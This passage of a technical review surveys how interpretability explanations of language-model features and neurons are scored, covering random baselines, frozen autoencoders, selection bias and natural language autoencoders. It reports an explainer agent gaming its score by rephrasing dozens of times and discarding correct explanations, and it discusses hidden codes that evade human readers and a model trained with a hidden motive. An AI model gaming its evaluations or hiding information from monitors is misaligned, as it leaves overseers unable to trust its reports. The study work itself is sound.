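A random network can have such features because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions for different words and z, a list of mostly zeros, records which words are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. Real networks also include nonlinear steps. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a small random network seemed to make some inputs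 sparser, but they leave open how much this contributes to their main results.

A person can see at a glance that the first feature responds to "Stark". The explainer described it less accurately, as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A better explainer would probably have raised the random network's score. One feature from the trained network was much harder to interpret, because it was active on "in JDK", on parts of a file path and on an unprintable character.

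These results are good evidence that an SAE can get a high average score without finding anything the model learned. They aren't evidence that the score misjudges what people understand, since a feature for a single word is among the easiest to understand. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, fits this reading. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, which the SAE may describe accurately.

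A blind intruder test with features from trained and random networks would show whether the scores diverge from human understanding. If people did equally well on both kinds of features, the similar scores would accurately reflect how readable the features are.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find a simple measure that separates trained networks from random ones. They took the texts with a feature's highest activations and calculated how the feature's total activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

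H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent ideas that different words can express. In the random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise across layers in the same way.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features were active on many tokens without any pattern. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. Such features are active on varied words, but their activity can still be predicted from a short explanation. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores.

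The average score hides this difference because a feature for one word counts as much as a feature for an idea. Reporting entropy alongside it would help, although entropy depends on tokens rather than meanings, so "happy", "glad" and "cheerful" would give the same value as three unrelated words. The researchers also calculated entropy only from strong activations, which tend to look more uniform than weaker ones.

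### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three designs:

- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions keep their random starting values throughout training.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
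- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine each feature's activity stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained all of these SAEs, each with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini explain 200 features from each SAE, using up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated each feature. GPT-4o mini then used each explanation to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't, so guessing would score 0.50. With the BatchTopK design, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines, and the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

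The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The abstract's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability is therefore too broad. Its other comparisons also depend on the baseline. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is a perfect copy. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

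| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract compares the ordinary SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the other two. No single baseline came close to the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The researchers ran the interpretability test only once for each SAE, so the difference of 0.02 or 0.03 in interpretability scores could be due to chance.

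### What the frozen autoencoders could still learn

Chanin's shuffling test showed that the interpretability score doesn't depend directly on the decoder, so freezing the decoder from the start can affect the score only by changing what the encoder learns. In both designs with a restricted decoder, the encoder could still learn any pattern of activity that helped with reconstruction. High scores from these SAEs show that clear features don't require learned decoder directions, but such features may still require learning.

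The soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions that partly match meaningful ones. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular meaningful direction. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with the meaningful one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of such an SAE being able to match a given direction fully is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and had less effect on probing and editing, but the researchers don't report interpretability scores for the stricter limits.

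The frozen encoder is the better null comparison for this score because it randomises the part that decides when a feature is active, and the score did fall in that comparison. An earlier post, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, also found that learned features scored better than random directions. Learned features usually have the advantage of a threshold that removes weak activations, but they still scored significantly better without it.

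It is unsurprising that some of the frozen encoder's features scored well. Even a random encoder takes its input from the activations of a trained language model, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that annotators saw patterns in most of the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Neither study combined a random encoder with a random network, which would remove more of the learning.

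Korznikov and colleagues did not recruit people to judge features, but they inspected some of the highest-scoring features from the frozen SAEs and found themes such as future events and deadlines. They also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an image model, by looking at pictures from four levels of activation. Some trained features were clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous. These informal checks give no reason to think people would have disagreed sharply with the scores.

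Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three frozen designs on the same data and report the gap between the new SAE and each design on every measure. For interpretability, the gap to the frozen encoder would be the most informative.

### Artificial data with known features

The same paper tested whether SAEs can find features known in advance. The researchers created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct L0. They counted a true feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a high cosine similarity with it.

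In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%.

These percentages give rare and common features equal weight. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features, so they captured much more of the data than "7% to 9%" suggests. The missed rare features would still be a concern for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

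The simpler version, in which all features were equally common, is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

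Both versions show that even an SAE with the right size and sparsity can achieve a good fit without learning the right features, though neither measures interpretability.

### Features that several autoencoders find

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the most common features should be stable across separately trained SAEs. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and an SAE too small to represent all of them recovers the most common ones first. If SAE features mostly reflected their random starting values, separately trained SAEs should find different ones.

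They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful once the two sometimes appear apart. A combined word like "sidewalktree" might seem efficient in a very small vocabulary, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". For the same reason, an SAE with the right sparsity should be more likely to learn atomic features than arbitrary mixtures.

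Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that embed whole texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Among SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For PCA directions, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

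Chance can't explain these matches, because even the best of 131,072 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1 with a given feature. The matches are also hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary SAEs learn little more than soft-frozen ones. If two soft-frozen features with different starting points both moved as far as possible towards the same meaningful direction, their similarity would be only about 0.36. This argument assumes the SAEs started from different random directions.

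The results are also relevant to feature splitting. The researchers checked how well single features matched labelled concepts at different levels of generality, such as places and biological species. On average, the two largest SAE sizes did best at every level. For words beginning with "a", the general feature got worse as SAEs grew, then improved. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest, so some splitting may come from allowing too few active features.

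Results from language models are less encouraging. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In five models whose activations vary mostly along one dominant direction, 47% to 63% of all features recurred across SAEs, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones did. Each SAE split the dominant direction among a different set of features, and these sets reconstructed it equally well.

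When a feature fails to reappear in a new SAE, the information it represented may still be there. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines whether such a feature is absent or whether the new SAE describes the same region of activations with different directions. The paper also warns that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible.

A feature for "Stark" could also recur in every SAE trained on a random network, because the word is in the data each time. Stability therefore can't show that a model learned a feature, and it doesn't measure whether people can understand one. But stability is evidence that the frozen designs don't fully explain how ordinary SAEs behave.

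### Neurons described by agents

The company Goodfire has gone back to studying neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They evaluated the descriptions with four tests:

- In detection, a judge used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
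- Mode classification concerns the different roles, or modes, that one neuron can have. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.
- In simulation, a judge predicted the neuron's activity at each token. For strong activations, the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- In input synthesis, a model used the description to write new texts. These activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

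A vague description can pass detection against random text more easily than simulation or input synthesis. The study also uses random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons do together in circuits, and the same comparison would help interpret the 95%. If descriptions of random directions did nearly as well against random text, the 95% would be weak evidence that neurons are special.

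The main results come from judge models and measured activity, with no human ratings. They show that a description can predict much of what a neuron does, but not that a person would find the neuron easy to understand.

The best-known number in this debate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata used them to estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He says the exact figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing".

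One of his examples shows how much the second choice matters. During training, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who knows this history can see a connection, but a reader might reasonably count two unrelated patterns from the final texts alone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similarly favourable view by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be active on several unrelated inputs, so this doesn't contradict the older findings about polysemantic neurons.

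Other researchers have questioned how far Goodfire's results generalise. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not be enough for that.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested Goodfire's claim that only a small share of neurons matters for each token. Goodfire had kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons it tested, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 models and found that larger models usually needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a short description, a person would have to read a great many of them to follow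 one prediction.

The reply also includes a null comparison for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, and the neurons in these groups look unusually selective. The researchers replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens first. They haven't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

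inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with a labelling study. Its result will depend partly on whether the labellers treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as one thing or two.

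## Explanations written for people and explanations written for the score

Whether a feature seems to have one meaning depends partly on how someone describes it. A researcher studying a feature may want to record its exceptions and effects, while an automated score only measures how well a judge can use the description to predict the feature's activity. In one small study, explanations by interpretability researchers scored far below those of a language model. The cause of that gap matters because researchers increasingly revise, select and train explanations to raise the score.

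### Faults in automated explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) first looked for faults in explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features. They compared Delphi's explanations with ones written by a person for the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. By their criteria, a good explanation accounts for most of a feature's activations in one or two short sentences. It also stays accurate on edge cases, has clear boundaries, and mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

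Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one criterion.

| Fault | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input, although the feature's effect on the output explained it better | 7 | Missed that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
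| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about weekdays and times, where a person needed 14 |

With 50 features, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the authors' own criteria, and an explanation can fail some of them without scoring lower. For example, an 89-word list is tedious for a person, but a language-model judge may apply it easily.

### Experts, an agent and the standard pipeline

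Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults. It could look up weak and strong activations, write new texts to test a hypothesis, change a feature's activation to see the effect on the model's output, and score its own explanations. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 for a million features. Paulo and colleagues had estimated that writing a million ordinary explanations would cost $200.

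Interpretability researchers also used Neuronpedia and their own experiments to write explanations meant to satisfy the criteria above. The next table gives the average scores on the 27 features that had all three kinds of explanation.

| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
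| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with average scores of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' average was 67.6%, so they were 14 to 16 percentage points behind on average, not the 24 to 26 in the summary's comparison. On detection alone, they were 23 to 27 points behind.

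The three had nearly the same embedding scores, so the experts had evidently mentioned roughly the right words and subjects. But a condition such as "only in the phrase 'to date'" may change an embedding very little, so this score can't show whether the experts' conditions were correct. It also had the weakest correlation with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

The experts' low scores are unlikely to be due to chance. If all three methods were equally good, the experts would come first on one or none of the 27 features in only about 1 in 4,000 such studies. The small sample mainly limits how far the result generalises, because all 27 features came from one layer of one model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge.

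### The "so far" feature

One feature shows how a more complete explanation can score worse. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, that the feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Every text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a judge that applied both literally would accept only a few more texts with the expert's, those containing "thus far" or "to date". If the test had 100 active and 100 inactive texts, as in the main experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the judge made 5 mistakes with Delphi's explanation and 82 with the expert's. A literal reading could produce the 77 extra mistakes only if at least 77 of the inactive texts contained one of those phrases, which is hardly possible unless someone had chosen the texts for them.

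Most of the gap must therefore come from how the judge used the sentence. It may have misapplied the conditions and accepted texts just because they contained "to", one of the most common words in English. Or it may have rejected texts that contained only one of the phrases. Most people would probably have applied the same sentence more accurately.

Another of the experts' explanations, which described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, is harder to defend. It scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 50%, so the texts that seemed to fit it tended to be the inactive ones. It had done well in manual tests, but "nonstandard" is vague, and a human reader might have made the same mistakes as the judge.

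### Why the experts scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the judge penalised carefully qualified explanations. A feature's strongest activations make up less than 2% of the total, and the rest are much noisier. An explanation that covers the noisier ones needs conditions, which confuse the judge. The "so far" feature supports this view.

Human explanations don't generally get lower scores, though. The person who wrote explanations for Paulo and colleagues did as well as Llama 70B on fuzzing and better on simulation. Unlike that person, the experts in the newer study tried to cover edge cases and effects on the output. They may also have been at a disadvantage because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both Delphi and the agent, then judged all three sets. It may apply explanations in its own style more easily, which a judge from another company could help to test.

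Some of the experts' explanations may also have been less useful to any reader for predicting when a feature is active. For the feature related to applications, the expert described the word that the feature anticipates, which gives a judge little to look for in the text. This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations better by their criteria, but the experts wrote them to meet those criteria, and no independent readers rated either set. A direct test would give some readers the experts' explanations and others Delphi's, and ask both groups to predict when the feature is active.

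Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence of a ceiling, because many features may have no clean one-sentence description. They grouped the 27 features by how much of each feature's activation fell on its most common token.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
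| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The automated methods did worse on features active on many different tokens, which suggests that such features are harder to describe. But that difficulty can't explain the experts' low scores, because the experts were about 20 points behind even on the first group, where one token accounts for at least half of the activation and a simple description should be possible.

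Evidence also suggests that the automated methods could still be improved. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several ways of explaining a feature and kept the one with the highest score, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports that agents that tested and revised their explanations predicted the activity of difficult features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One such feature, which had seemed opaque to the researchers, turned out to respond to parallels between concepts.

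### Picking the best of several

The script may have succeeded because trying several explanations produced a better one, but keeping the one with the highest score also favours explanations that scored well by chance.

Suppose ten explanations of a feature are equally good, with a true score of 0.70. Each measured score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what a test on 84 texts would produce. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winner is

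0.70 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.78

The winning explanation appears 0.08 better than it is. That is more than many reported differences between SAE designs, so it could easily decide a comparison if only one method had this advantage. With 25 candidates, the expected gain from luck rises to 0.10. Only errors that differ between candidates contribute to this gain. If every explanation fails on the same confusing text, those failures don't inflate the winner's score.

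In practice, some explanations are better than others. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring of ten explanations will have a measured score of about 0.81 and a true score of about 0.75. Selection then finds a better explanation, but the measured improvement is twice the true one. Scoring the winner again on new texts would remove the exaggeration.

Selection can also distort a count of wins. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model explain a feature once and then revise the explanation up to four times. They ranked all the versions on seven measures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, a revision ranked first for about 80% of features, which they present as a consistent improvement.

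But there were four revisions and only one original. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a revision scored highest only about 64% of the time. On the larger of two samples, the original scored highest for 39% of features, more than twice as often as any single revision.

The chance figure is lower if the revisions resemble one another, because near-copies amount to fewer separate attempts, so some of the improvement may be genuine. For one feature, the original explanation mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, while all four revisions correctly described the texts as informal French, and all four ranked higher. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, on new texts.

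### Revising until the score rises

An agent that sees its score while it works can make many more attempts. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%, without investigating further. If random errors had a standard deviation of only 0.01, the best of 45 equally good versions would score about 0.02 too high on average. Fuzzing may be especially vulnerable, because van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording an explanation could change its fuzzing score considerably.

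In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used the tool for studying a feature's effect on the output, since the results didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. Goodhart's law describes this problem, and developers risked it when they selected topic models by NPMI.

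Revision can be useful. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations. Unlike the agent's 45 rephrasings, a revision prompted by a real counterexample adds information about the neuron. GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did at the time.

### Training an explainer on the winners

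The research organisation Transluce trained its explainer on descriptions selected by score. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, treating positive and negative activations separately. A second model, which they had trained for simulation scoring, scored every description on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones. The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini to write the highest-scoring descriptions directly.

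Some of the differences between candidates were too large to be chance. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a description listing these fragments scored 0.86, while four others scored between 0.01 and 0.28. After the explainer was trained on the highest-scoring descriptions, its best of 50 attempts matched the original model's best of about 150. For a public database of all 458,752 neurons, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 25 descriptions from the trained explainer for each neuron.

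On 100 neurons, the trained explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert was one of the authors, chosen for consistently scoring higher than three colleagues. The expert could see the score and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure outscores a person making a few attempts, but not that a typical automated description outscores a typical human one.

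Choi and colleagues guarded against lucky scores by choosing the best descriptions from both sources on one set of texts and comparing them on another. In a separate check, automated descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on average on new texts.

However, new texts can't correct a bias in the judge. If a judge scores a certain style too highly, descriptions in that style will score well on every set of texts, and an explainer trained on the highest-scoring descriptions will learn to write that way. The risk was higher here because the researchers had trained the judge on descriptions from the original GPT-4o mini, including some that an earlier version of the judge had picked as best. They warn that the judge may have learned connections between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and so may favour descriptions that are harder to interpret.

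As a check, Choi and colleagues also scored both sets of descriptions with Llama 70B, which they had not trained for the task. The automated descriptions still did better, by 0.38 to 0.34, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on the trained judge. No one has tested whether people would also predict the neurons' activity better from the automated descriptions. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions from people and training the judge to match them.

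### Text that rebuilds an activation

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that writes explanations without a judge and trains them directly on a measure of fit. A natural language autoencoder describes everything a model's activations contain at one token, rather than the behaviour of one feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns the list of activations h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces a list ĥ that should match the original:

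h → z → ĥ

The verbaliser's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so a text gets a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from it. The verbaliser writes several texts for each list of activations, and training makes the texts with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the texts it receives.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers encourage readability by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a model would be thinking about at that point. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. When the copies are first trained on the summaries, explained variance starts at around 0.3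 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

### What supports the readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain information that an activation should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Performance on five such tests improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on one test. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing autoencoders.

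Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When asked to continue a rhyme about a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words too, and ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

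The edit might just have promoted the word "mouse", so a second experiment avoided naming the desired answer. The model had been asked for an odd number but told that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the setup and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service.

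The two copies could also develop a private code. If information were hidden in the exact wording of the explanations, rewording them should destroy it. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

The strongest support comes from findings that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

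The method also helped with a task that has a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive and had AI agents try to discover it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with access to the explanations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

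### False statements and good reconstruction

The explanations often contain false statements. One explanation for the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

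The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, but the writing got worse. Removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings with other methods. Readers can easily check claims about the text, but it may be impossible for them to detect a false claim about the model's reasoning by reading alone.

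Zhang and Turner tested how far good reconstruction depends on true statements. They trained two autoencoders for a small Qwen model, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. At the end of training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Claude judged only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims to be plausible, down from 21% at the start of training, and 0.7% of the second's.

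Both could reconstruct well partly because their explanations usually named the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained to write only the part about the end of the text still explained 67% of the variance. Training removed useless words. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of training. But a false statement can remain if it helps the reconstructor, for example by being wrong in a consistent way.

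*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also found that, in three open models, false or unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, even as the explanations became more informative. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. These percentages are not pure error rates, because a claim the text doesn't support may still be right about the model, for instance if it describes what the model expects next. A language model that read only the explanations still answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the texts correctly.

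Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that the text describes the activation correctly. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "dog" and "recipe" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Reconstruction would be exactly as good, but the explanations would mislead human readers.

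Denamganaï then tested how well language model judges could use real explanations to pick out a true account of a conversation. Scores are percentages of the possible improvement over a judge given mismatched evidence. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, judges that read the explanations scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. Judges that read the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%.

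A single token's activations may lack some details of a conversation, but a second test showed that the explanations can also omit information the activations do contain. The models answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned it.

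## What a score leaves out about a feature's effects

Most automated scores test explanations of when a feature is active, not of what it makes the model do. A feature can respond to one thing and promote another, so an accurate explanation of its activity may mislead a reader about its effects. Features with obvious effects but no simple pattern in the texts that activate them tend to get low scores.

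### The "reputation" feature

One feature in Gemma 2 9B has an effect that is easy to describe. The feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation. But Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and many different texts can lead up to such a word. To describe them all, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts the next word.

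Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one that causes a change in the model's output that is easy to put into words. They score explanations of such changes with intervention scoring. The explainer first sees ten short prompts and the tokens that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the feature, and it summarises what the feature promotes. The model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A judge reads each continuation and computes how likely the explanation is to follow it. The score is

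S = average over prompts of [log P(z | i) − log P(z | g)]

where z is the explanation, i is the continuation with the intervention and g is the ordinary one. If the explanation "reputation" has a log probability of −9 after the ordinary text and −6 after the altered text, the difference is 3, so the intervention has made the explanation about 20 times as likely.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model ends up writing the same few words after every prompt. A comparison between features is therefore fair only if the interventions disturb the model equally. Paulo and colleagues measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's ordinary probabilities for the next token, p, and the altered ones, q:

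KL = Σ p(t) log[p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t. An intervention that changes nothing has a KL divergence of 0, and one that shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 50–50 to 90–10 has a KL divergence of 0.51. For each feature, a program adjusts the intervention until the average KL divergence over prompts is close to a chosen value.

In layer 32 of the model, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. This suggests that some features with low fuzzing scores can be understood through their effects. It doesn't show that a good explanation of a feature's activity predicts its effects badly, because the two scores rate different explanations, one of the feature's inputs and one of its effects. The relationship was weak or absent in early layers, where all intervention scores were small, and in layer 41. Features from a trained SAE had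 clearly higher intervention scores than features from a random one, a null comparison that some other scores fail.

*FADE* and *Semantic Regexes* include a related measure called faithfulness, which compares how often the model's text matches an explanation when the feature is strengthened and when it is switched off. The version in *Semantic Regexes* uses whichever strength gives the most matches. It doesn't hold the size of the disturbance constant, so a feature that produces matching text only at an extreme strength can still score well.

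### Two tests of GPT-4's neuron explanations

Soon after the first large set of automated explanations appeared, researchers raised the problem that scores can leave out a feature's effects. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Their test of activity covered 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected sentences in which the neuron was active, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the active tokens fitted the explanation.

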